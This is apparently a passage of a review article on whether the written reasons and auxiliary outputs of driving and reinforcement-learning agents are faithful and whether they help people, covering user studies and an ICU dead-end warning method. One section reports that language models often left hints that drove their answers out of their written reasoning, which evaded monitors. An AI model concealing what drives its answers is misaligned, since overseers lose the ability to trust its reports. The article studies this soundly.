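- **Negate:** use a fixed template to deny the decision, for instance by stating that there is no need to stop.

A path can also shift because of wording alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted the shift that this caused. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres on average and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the edit is 0.6. For comparison, they also measured how far each path moved when they blanked the cameras. The average shifts, in metres, were:

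| Model (dataset) | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION (DriveLM) | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
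| Alpamayo 1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's and ORION's paths changed more when their text was deleted or replaced with filler than when its meaning was changed. On average, deleting or replacing the text moved the paths 15.7 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did, while the three edits that changed the meaning moved them only 3.3 per cent as much. ORION's path moved slightly less when the edited text called for a different action than when it was a paraphrase with the same meaning.

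Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Changing the meaning of the reason moved its path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did, but deleting the reason had no more effect than paraphrasing it. The images alone seem to lead to roughly the same path as the images and the reason together, so the reason may be largely redundant in normal driving, even though a different reason can change the path.

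Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and actions are weakly coupled. That conclusion depends partly on their comparison with blanking the cameras, which makes a car drive blind. A fifth of that effect is still substantial. The "mistake" edit moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane. But these distances don't indicate direction, so they don't show that the path moved the way the new reason described.

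The two Alpamayo versions also give some evidence about reinforcement learning. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a reinforcement learning stage, but Manalu and colleagues note that the released model had only supervised training, while Alpamayo 1.5 had both. The newer model reacted six to seven times as strongly to "swap" and "negate", but only a third more strongly to "mistake". Reinforcement learning may not explain all of this increase. Manalu and colleagues treat the training as the only difference between the models, but *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

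### Removing the object that the reason names

Manalu and colleagues then edited the images instead of the text. For example, if a reason mentioned a stopped truck, they erased the truck and its shadow from every camera view and had the model generate a new reason and a new path. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

In their new reasons, the models never treated the erased object as still present, so they weren't simply repeating stock phrases about trucks. But the new path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path barely changed. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such failures but no rate.

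In the unedited outputs, when AutoVLA's reason specified left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. The path matched the reason in only 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is about the rate expected by chance.

AutoVLA therefore has high correlational faithfulness, although the earlier edits showed that the meaning of its text has little effect on its path. The driving instruction that AutoVLA receives may be a common cause of both the text and the path. For example, an instruction to turn left can lead AutoVLA to write a sentence about turning left and also to plan a path to the left.

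The poor result for the Alpamayo models may be partly a measurement problem. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a scene in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a bin. The car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it, but the road bent right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the sideways position of the path's end, which could count a correct nudge like this one as an error.

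### Reasons that can cause a crash

Nguyen and colleagues ran similar tests on ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator. ORION's stated intentions to speed up, slow down or keep its speed agreed with its actions in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation. To test whether the text caused the actions, the researchers took a reason that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over three seconds by 0.437 metres. Shuffling the reason's words into nonsense shortened the distance by 0.429 metres, and replacing the text with repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. The text therefore affected ORION's driving, but not through its meaning.

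Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the reasons. On an empty road, inserting a reason about a stopped car reduced the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.391 metres, and inserting a reason to accelerate increased it by 0.083 metres. When the stopped-car reason was inserted at every step, the car travelled 20.1 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds. The effects on Alpamayo-R1 were three to five times weaker.

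The researchers then placed real obstacles on the simulated road and inserted the claim that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped without this claim, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that blocked the lane. A false reason could therefore override the images when the obstacle was small, but not when it was large and obvious.

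When actions depend on written reasons, a mistake in the text can become a mistake in the driving. The danger may be smaller on real roads. The Alpamayo models learned from real camera images, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the models depended more on the text because CARLA looked unfamiliar. They therefore regard the effect sizes as upper bounds. The difference in images may also help explain why they call the link between reasons and actions in Alpamayo 1.5 strong, while Manalu and colleagues, who used real images, call it weak.

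### Useful reasons and faithful reasons

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, writing about the scene might lead the model to extract better features, even if the written conclusion has no effect on the planner.

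The researchers compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the model's written reason had changed and whether the old and new reasons fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers measured which version of the model planned a path closer to the human driver's. Sideways errors fell most reliably when the new reason was better than the old one, but they also fell when neither reason fitted the scene and when the old reason was better. When the two reasons were of similar quality, forward errors fell about equally whether or not the reasons fitted the scene.

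This suggests that reinforcement learning can improve driving without improving the explanations. The evidence isn't strong, because some of the six categories contain few of the 200 samples, and Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive. The comparison also can't show whether either version's written reasons affected its actions, because nobody edited the reasons to see if the actions changed.

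### Rewarding consistency

Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model of their own to be more consistent. It writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, such as "yield" and "keep lane", before it plans the path. They call a trace consistent if it passes five checks:

1. The description fits the image.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The decision follows from the justification.
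4. The path carries out the decision.
5. The path does what the justification describes.

A critic, which is a smaller model called Pinocchio, estimates the probability c that each check is passed. It learned from 40,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reward for the driving model combines the path error with the critic's estimates:

reward = −(path error) + Σ λ · log c,

where λ sets the weight of each check. The logarithm makes a single contradiction expensive. With λ = 1, five estimates of 0.9 add up to −0.53, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the sum falls to −2.03. A further term, left out here, rewards the correct output format.

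The researchers compared this model with four others that started from the same supervised model. They trained the models in the United States and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The table shows the supervised model, the model trained with the critic and two of the four alternatives. The other two alternatives passed all five checks in 25.0 and 43.9 per cent of cases.

| Reward | Passed all five checks | Average path error |
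|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 27.7% | 6.117 |
| Path error alone | 43.4% | 4.169 |
| Path error and similarity to reference reasons | 57.5% | 4.282 |
| Path error and the critic | 61.4% | 4.324 |

Foutter and colleagues report improvements of 4 and 18 per cent, but these are differences in percentage points, from 57.5 and 43.4 per cent to 61.4 per cent. The path error was also about 4 per cent higher than with the path reward alone. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and evaluated the results, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. Gemini's judgements matched the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of clear cases, depending on the check, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

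Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model's reason and path both responded correctly and matched each other in 7.6 per cent of the scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement therefore amounts to about five scenes instead of three. Judged separately, their model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8 per cent of scenes and its reason in only 18.2 per cent. Most of the paths that responded to the hazard had no matching reason, which suggests that the planner often reacted to the images directly.

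### Why consistency does not establish faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning strictly faithful if each step depends only on the one before it and the path depends only on the final decision. A model that reasons this way could not write "yield" and then speed up. Strict faithfulness therefore requires the path to be consistent with the text, and a clear contradiction shows that something other than the text influenced the path.

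A written reason can agree with an action without influencing it, because both can have a common cause. Suppose a car outputs "Slow down because a pedestrian is stepping onto the crossing", but its planner detects the pedestrian in the image and doesn't use the sentence. The car can still pass all five checks in every scene, and only changing the sentence would reveal the problem.

A reward for consistency has the same limitation, because such a car would receive the full reward. Training with this reward can remove visible contradictions from the text, which makes the text more useful to readers, but it might also make a rationalisation harder to detect.

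A model's written reasons can influence its actions more than another model's do, even if its actions match them less often. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Alpamayo 1.5's actions matched its text less often than ORION's did in most situations, but only Alpamayo's actions depended on what the text meant. Some of the mismatches were due to timing, since the car had often braked early and almost stopped while the text still called for slowing down.

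### Training the planner to obey a decision

The planner can ignore the text because the images usually contain everything it needs. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) address this with training data in which the images are not enough. Their model states one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as the speed to reach. The same kind of decision can be derived from any path with a fixed rule. For instance, a path counts as "slow down" if the car's speed falls by more than 1 metre per second but the car doesn't stop.

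For each scene recorded in the CARLA simulator, the researchers kept the expert driving program's route but changed the speed along it to create a path for every other safe and legal decision. The planner then had to produce different paths from the same images, and it could identify the correct one only from the stated decision. Causal self-talk uses a similar idea when it removes information from an agent's memory to make the message useful.

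With this training, the planned path contradicted the stated decision in 1.8 per cent of frames on ten simulated routes, compared with 83.5 per cent for MindDrive, the earlier model on which Commit2Drive builds. When the researchers forced a different decision, the path followed it at least 99 per cent of the time. The extra paths contributed most to this consistency, as training without them raised the share of contradictions from 2 to 25 per cent. Commit2Drive drove about as well as MindDrive, with a driving score of 78.50 against MindDrive's published 78.04.

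The car's actual behaviour still differed from the stated decision in 52.4 per cent of frames. Each plan covers three seconds, but the car makes a new plan long before it has finished the old one, so it may follow a plan to slow down only briefly. A passenger who reads the decision and watches the car would often see a mismatch, even though the planner followed the decision at every step.

The method also makes the path match only the stated decision, not the stated reason. If the model outputs "slow down because of the cyclist", the vehicle's path will include slowing down, but the model may have made that decision because of a red light.

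### Checking the text while the car drives

Yu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and try to detect contradictions as they happen. They examined by hand 150 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5 and the paths that came with them. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they cited something the images did not support, such as a lead vehicle that was really in the next lane. Reasons for routine driving, such as following another car, were right more often than reasons for changing lanes. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that did not match them.

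A second AI model then judged whether each path matched its reason. The best judges often mistook a bend in the road for a lane change when given only the path's coordinates and speeds. Every judge did better when also given the car's position relative to its lane. With this information, the best one, Claude Opus 5.5, found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.82. Without it, the same model found 18 and raised 15 false alarms.

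Paths that did not match their written reasons were unsafe more often (7 of 26) than paths that did (2 of 74). But the check is reliable only if the reason is sound, because a car that correctly follows a bad reason would pass. In this study, people had already removed the unreliable reasons.

Speed is another obstacle, because Alpamayo plans ten times a second. One language model needed 3.75 seconds per check, enough time for about 38 new plans. A model that outputs only a probability for each possible score took about 0.1 seconds, but its F1 score was 0.65. Yu and colleagues tested the checks on recorded plans, so it isn't yet known whether acting on an alarm would make driving safer.

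### Written reasoning in language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can also give written reasoning that omits what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to exam questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. These models are now old, but the problem persists. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Duzan and Cooper Stickland, in which monitors that read a model's reasoning were far worse at detecting changes in behaviour when the cause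 was implicit than when it was an explicit instruction.

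## Do these outputs help people understand and predict an agent?

An output can report exactly what the policy acted on and still be useless to the reader. Only experiments with people can show whether it helps, and these are fairly rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study.

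### What the experiments measure

Researchers may ask people to predict an agent's next action, describe its strategy, choose the better of two agents or find the cause of an error. They also ask how satisfied people are with an explanation and how much they trust the agent.

Someone can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A passenger who has noticed that the car always waits for a long gap can predict its actions without knowing why it waits. Another passenger may know that the car puts safety ahead of progress, but not whether it will accept a gap of four seconds. Satisfaction depends on how clear an explanation seems, so a satisfied reader may have learned nothing. Trust is especially hard to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it. If a display shows that the car has failed to detect a cyclist, the passenger's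 trust should fall.

### Reward bars and heatmaps in a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran an early controlled experiment with 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, though 97 participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers built a simple game of this kind, in which the agent must repeatedly attack one of four objects on a map. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage.

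One group saw bar charts that split each action's Q-value by type of reward. A second group saw heatmaps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and the explanation, so the experiment tested whether explanations of past decisions help people predict later ones. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

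The group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The effect of heatmaps was weaker and may have been due to chance (p = 0.086).

The bars also revealed a fault. The agent expected penalties for harming allies even when it was about to attack an enemy, because it had learned the value of a policy that sometimes acted at random. All eight people who noticed this had seen the bars, but most people who saw the bars missed it. Heatmaps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, since 10 of the 15 who noticed had seen heatmaps.

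The results for prediction were much less clear. No explanation worked best throughout, and no group improved over the session. At four decisions, at least three quarters of the people without any explanation predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. At two other decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and every group did worse than random guessing. Everyone who had only reward bars got one of these wrong, apparently because the bars didn't show how much the agent's own health mattered.

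At three decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. At one of them, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. People without explanations could guess this with a simple rule, while some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, much longer than the few seconds a passenger has at a junction.

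### Recognising an agent's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could identify an agent's preferences. They ran two online experiments, with 127 and 159 participants after screening. The first used four agents that drove on a simulated motorway and received different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. The second used three Pac-Man agents with different preferences for ordinary pills, power pills and ghosts. For each pair of rewards, participants judged which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent between them.

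The researchers independently varied whether participants saw reward bars and how the situations shown to them were chosen. The situations came either from a random sample of the agent's behaviour or from HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects moments when the choice of action greatly affects the expected return.

Reward bars significantly improved people's judgements in both experiments. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars brought no significant overall benefit in either experiment. The combination may help when an agent's preferences are close in strength. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people were right 55 per cent of the time with both aids, 44 with bars alone, 26 with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18 with neither. But the uncertainty ranges for both aids and for bars alone overlap widely.

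People who saw reward bars understood the agents better than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they were no more satisfied. If Septon and colleagues had measured only satisfaction, they would have missed the main benefit of the bars.

The researchers acknowledge that the task suited reward bars, because the bars show almost exactly what participants had to judge. The groups with bars saw still images instead of videos, so the bars were not the only difference between groups. The agents also learned with HRA, whose estimates for each part of the reward can be far off, so participants may have inferred the agents' priorities correctly from inaccurate forecasts.

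### Confident and wrong

The experiment by Towers and colleagues gave less encouraging results. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. For each question, the 100 participants saw one situation with one explanation and had to identify which of the four goals the agent had, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They also rated their confidence in each answer and how well they understood each type of explanation.

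| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when confident or very confident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Heatmap | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the sentence about as well as the video, but they identified the goal little better than chance when given the sentence. They were confident or very confident in 55 per cent of those answers, but only 28 per cent of these confident answers were right. Confidence predicted accuracy only for the video.

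The auxiliary output in this comparison is the reward forecast, which builds on the researchers' earlier method of splitting Q-values by time step. It helped mainly with the agent that tried to die, whose goal people identified 50.5 per cent of the time. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could tell its goal from the sign. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30 per cent. The forecast showed when rewards would come and how large they would be, but not what they were for. Septon and colleagues labelled each reward in their bars, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

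### Finding out why an agent failed

An output can also help people diagnose a failure. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a small grid world with fictional recipes, then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agents failed or worked inefficiently. They had also trained a reverse world model alongside each agent, a network that predicts the situation that would have come before a given action and its result. It generates a picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the right action.

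All 70 participants watched videos of the agents and saw four snapshots from each. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with the generated picture. All the participants then picked the cause of the failure from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it. People with the pictures were right 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for the others. They took no longer and reported less mental effort. The hardest cause to identify was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need, which 27 per cent identified with the pictures and 3 per cent without.

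This is a large effect, but the researchers deliberately trained each agent on a single fixed layout. The generated pictures therefore probably resembled that layout, which made the task close to spotting the difference between two images. An agent trained in varied surroundings might not have a single expected layout to show. The control group also received no alternative explanation.

People who saw the pictures reported more trust, although they had only watched the agents do badly. The questionnaire asked about "the tool", so they may have been rating the error reports rather than the agents. If they were rating the agents, the pictures increased their trust in the agents while showing them why the agents failed.

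### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn such outputs into sentences, but researchers don't always test whether readers benefit. Kim and colleagues tested TalkToAgent, their system for explaining a water-tank controller, on 90 generated questions. The system chose the right explanation method up to 97.5 per cent of the time. The researchers judged the quality of the explanations themselves and recruited no participants, so the study doesn't show whether plant operators would understand the controller better.

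In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people predict an agent's actions. They approximated a search-and-rescue policy with a decision tree and had a language model explain the branch that led to each action, so the explanations come from the tree rather than the policy itself. The 29 participants predicted the agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. With the language model's explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as without any, and participants did about as well as with explanations by a human expert.

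Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They liked these explanations no more than ones a language model wrote from examples of the agent's behaviour, which were much less useful for prediction. In interviews, some participants said they liked an explanation as much or more even though it hadn't matched the agent's strategy. Participants also marked statements they thought were false, but their marks were not significantly related to the actual errors. The researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect invented content. They may be right, but the sample was small and the estimate too imprecise to rule out fairly good detection.

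Two other studies report better predictions with explanations that don't come from inside the policy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that people predicted a team's tasks better when explanations included how the agents depended on each other. In *CausalXRL* (2026), Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller gave eight experienced strategy-game players a graph of how the numbers of different units affect one another. They answered all eight prediction questions correctly with the graph and four of eight without it. The researchers call this result exploratory, and a few lucky answers could account for much of the gap.

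### Relying on an output that is wrong

In most of these experiments, the explanations were meant to be correct. A passenger also needs to notice when a display is wrong, and research on AI advice outside reinforcement learning suggests that people may not. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes evidence that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence without judging its content. In a neuroradiology study it cites, detailed and fluent reasons written by GPT-4, now an old model, led people to defer to wrong recommendations.

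How and when people receive an explanation seems to matter. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people who receive AI advice. Written and visual explanations did not significantly improve how well people distinguished good advice from bad, but questions from the AI did, perhaps because people had to think before accepting an answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that explanations helped when people trusted the AI too little, but that people relied on them too much when trust wasn't low. A display that is always on shows explanations in both cases.

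### What passengers make of a car's predictions

The closest evidence on inferred intentions comes from displays for passengers. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) showed 216 people a video of a ride through a busy German city. Groups saw different combinations of the objects the car had detected, its predictions about other road users and its own planned path. The predictions included coloured circles above pedestrians, showing whether they were likely to cross, and arrows showing the expected paths of other vehicles.

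People rated the displays of predictions worse than the other displays. Those who disliked a display also tended to think less of the car's abilities, so a confusing display can lower trust for reasons unrelated to how the car drives. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites an earlier comparison with a similar pattern, in which displaying the car's own planned path raised trust and displaying the predicted paths of other road users raised mental load.

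In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch such videos twice a day for three days. The pedestrian predictions came from a real neural network and were sometimes wrong or inconsistent. Participants had mixed reactions to these faults, but their trust rose over the three days. All the videos included the displays, so familiarity alone might explain the rise. It also isn't clear that trust should rise after people see a system make mistakes.

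Jansen and colleagues also cite a study by Omeiza and colleagues in which causal explanations of a car's driving helped people predict its actions but did not directly increase their trust in it.

### An experiment on inferred traits and interaction scores

No published experiment appears to have tested whether inferred driver traits or interaction scores help drivers, passengers or safety engineers. Findings about pedestrian intentions are a poor substitute, because a passenger can often see whether someone is about to cross but can't see that a driver is "aggressive" or has an interaction score of 98.

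A suitable experiment would use recordings of left turns, each ending just before the car decides whether to go. Researchers would randomly assign people to see no display, the inferred intention, the interaction score, both outputs, or a placebo display with plausible values from other scenes. The placebo would separate the effect of the information from the effect of having a display. Participants would have five seconds to predict whether the car will go and to say whether they would stop it.

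The reported intention should be wrong in some scenes. Before the study, the researchers should overwrite the report in every scene to check whether the policy acts on it. Without this check, someone who reads the display correctly could make a wrong prediction because the policy ignored the report. A display would count as helpful if people predicted the agent's actions better with it than with the placebo and, when the report was wrong, stopped dangerous turns at least as often as people without a display.

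An experiment of ordinary size would be enough. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct predictions from 60 to 70 per cent, it would need about 350 independent answers per group. If each person judged 20 scenes and answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, this would take just over 50 people per group, or about 260 in total.

Safety engineers would need a different task, because they have more time and look for faults across many drives. Researchers could give them recordings from policies with planted faults, such as treating every slow car as willing to yield. The researchers would then compare how many faults the engineers find with and without the outputs, how long this takes, and how often they report a fault that isn't there.

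## What can auxiliary outputs contribute to safety in practice?

Several groups could use auxiliary outputs to prevent harm, though an output that serves one group well may be useless to another. Safety engineers could search recordings for faults, a driver could take over when a display shows a warning, an investigator could read the logged outputs after a crash, and a manufacturer could cite them in arguing that a car is safe enough to sell. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that developers need to understand an algorithm's inner workings, while operators need to judge when to trust an agent and when to take control.

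### Four uses with different requirements

| Use | Accuracy | Timing | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in development | Can be modest, because engineers check each suspected fault | Hours or days are soon enough | Helpful, but further tests can supply it |
| Warning or handing over | High, with few false alarms | Early enough for someone to respond | Necessary if the warning concerns the policy's own decision |
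| Reconstructing an accident | The log must show what the network estimated, even if the estimate was wrong | At the moment of the decision | Necessary for that one decision |
| Supporting a safety argument | Known error rates in all the conditions of use | Before approval, and again after every update | Necessary if the argument depends on why the policy acts |

Finding faults is the least demanding use of auxiliary outputs, and researchers have already done it with reward bars and concept lists in games. Other explanation methods can do the same in medicine. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy to choose doses for simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in the simulator, which other researchers had built from about 17,000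 patient records. But when Gross removed the policy's inputs one at a time, he found that it depended mainly on earlier doses, not on the patient's changing condition. The simulator sorts patients into a limited number of typical states, so earlier doses may just be an easy way to recognise a state. Either way, the policy might fail with real patients, and its survival score did not reveal this risk.

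Timing can matter most for a warning. When researchers probed two driving policies, the signal of danger rose clearly only in the last second before a collision, too late for a passenger to take over. Faithfulness to the policy matters less if the warning only describes the surroundings. "Pedestrian ahead" is useful whenever it is true, however the policy uses that information.

An accident investigator needs to know why the policy made a particular decision. Suppose a self-driving car was hit while turning left, after it had reported a 99 per cent chance that the oncoming driver would yield. This suggests that the car turned because it misjudged the driver, but doesn't prove it. If the log also contains the observations, the memory state and the software version, investigators can rerun the network with a lower probability and see whether the car would have waited. An explanation that another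 model writes after the crash can't replace this test.

Manufacturers present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. An auxiliary output can support a specific claim in this argument, such as that the car detects pedestrians before it turns. Supporting such a claim takes many tests. An output that misses none of 300 independent dangerous situations could still have a true miss rate of 1 per cent, because an output with that rate would miss none of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

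### Estimating when death becomes unavoidable

Intensive care provides the most detailed example of auxiliary outputs as warnings. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) looked for medical dead ends, conditions from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. It aimed to identify treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment, because hospital data contain too few alternatives to learn the best one reliably.

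They trained two networks that estimate Q-values with different rewards. The first, Q_D, receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. The second, Q_R, receives +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither discounts the future, so the values can be read as probabilities. For a treatment a given in state s, Fatemi and colleagues prove that the exact value satisfies

−Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D.

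P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead end, F_D the probability of immediate death, and M_D the probability that the patient dies later despite the best possible care. Q_D is minus the sum of the three, so if they are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.08, Q_D is −0.20. The patient then has at least a 20 per cent risk of death after this treatment, even if every later decision is right.

The rule for limiting risky treatments is that a policy should choose a treatment with a probability of at most

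π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

The policy may therefore choose a treatment with Q_D = −0.8 at most 20 per cent of the time, and may never choose one that is certain to lead to a dead end. Because M_D can't be negative, the limit is always at least as strict as the risk of a dead end or immediate death requires. But it is only an upper limit, so the policy could still choose the treatment with an 80 per cent risk in one case out of five, even if another treatment carried a risk of 5 per cent. Fatemi and colleagues intend the rule for narrowing a doctor's options, not for choosing among them.

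If every stay ends in death or recovery, the exact values also satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D, so the second network adds no new information in theory. In practice, both networks' estimates contain errors, and requiring the estimates to agree filters out some of these errors.

### How early the warnings came

The data came from MIMIC-III, a database of patients treated at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 adults with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps with 44 measurements each, such as blood pressure and lactate. The 25 possible treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A recurrent network learned to summarise each patient's history in a memory state of 64 numbers by training on the auxiliary task of predicting the next measurements.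 The two value networks took this summary as input.

A red flag appeared when Q_D was at or below −0.25 and Q_R at or below 0.75. To flag a patient's condition, the researchers used the median value over all 25 treatments. The table shows how often they did so among the fifth of patients kept for testing:

| Time before death or discharge | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
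| 48 hours | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 hours | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 hours | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 hours | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Some warnings came two days before death, and few survivors were flagged at any of these times. But four hours before death, 78 per cent of the patients who died had no red flag, so doctors could not treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a patient was safe. A looser yellow flag, for values beyond −0.15 and 0.85, covered another 17.6 per cent of the patients who died and 1.5 per cent of survivors.

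The threshold for a red flag corresponds to a 25 per cent risk of death, whereas at a true dead end, where death is unavoidable, Q_D would be −1. The 25 per cent figure is not a reliable probability, because the researchers deliberately trained the networks on a higher proportion of deaths than occurred in the data. They warn that doctors should not read a red flag as proof of a dead end.

The networks also flagged 12.2 per cent of the treatments given 24 hours before death, compared with 0.6 per cent of those given to survivors at the same point. These data do not establish Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion that the flagged treatments reduced patients' chances of survival and that better ones were available.

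### What hospital records cannot show

A record contains only the outcome of the treatment a patient received, so the networks estimate the outcomes of the other 24 treatments from other patients, who may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) calls a hidden factor that affects both the chosen action and its outcome an unmeasured confounder. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient's skin has turned grey and give more vasopressors. If the patient dies and the record doesn't mention the skin, a network may attribute the death to the drug.

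Recorded differences between patients can mislead too. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared a learned policy with doctors' decisions for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The policy initially appeared better by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). But the reward depended largely on disability after three months, which reflects the severity of the stroke as well as the quality of the treatment. When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward predictable from the patients' initial condition, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.29).

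Another problem in the sepsis study is how it defined death. Fatemi and colleagues used the last recorded point before an expected death, which could be when staff disconnected life support or when a patient asked for treatment to stop. In one of their examples, the family asked to withdraw life support. The networks may therefore have learned partly to predict decisions to stop treatment. If doctors then stopped treating patients because of a red flag, the patients' deaths would make the flag appear correct. Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use their method to deny patients treatment. They also acknowledge that they did not test it at another hospital or ask clinicians to assess its advice.

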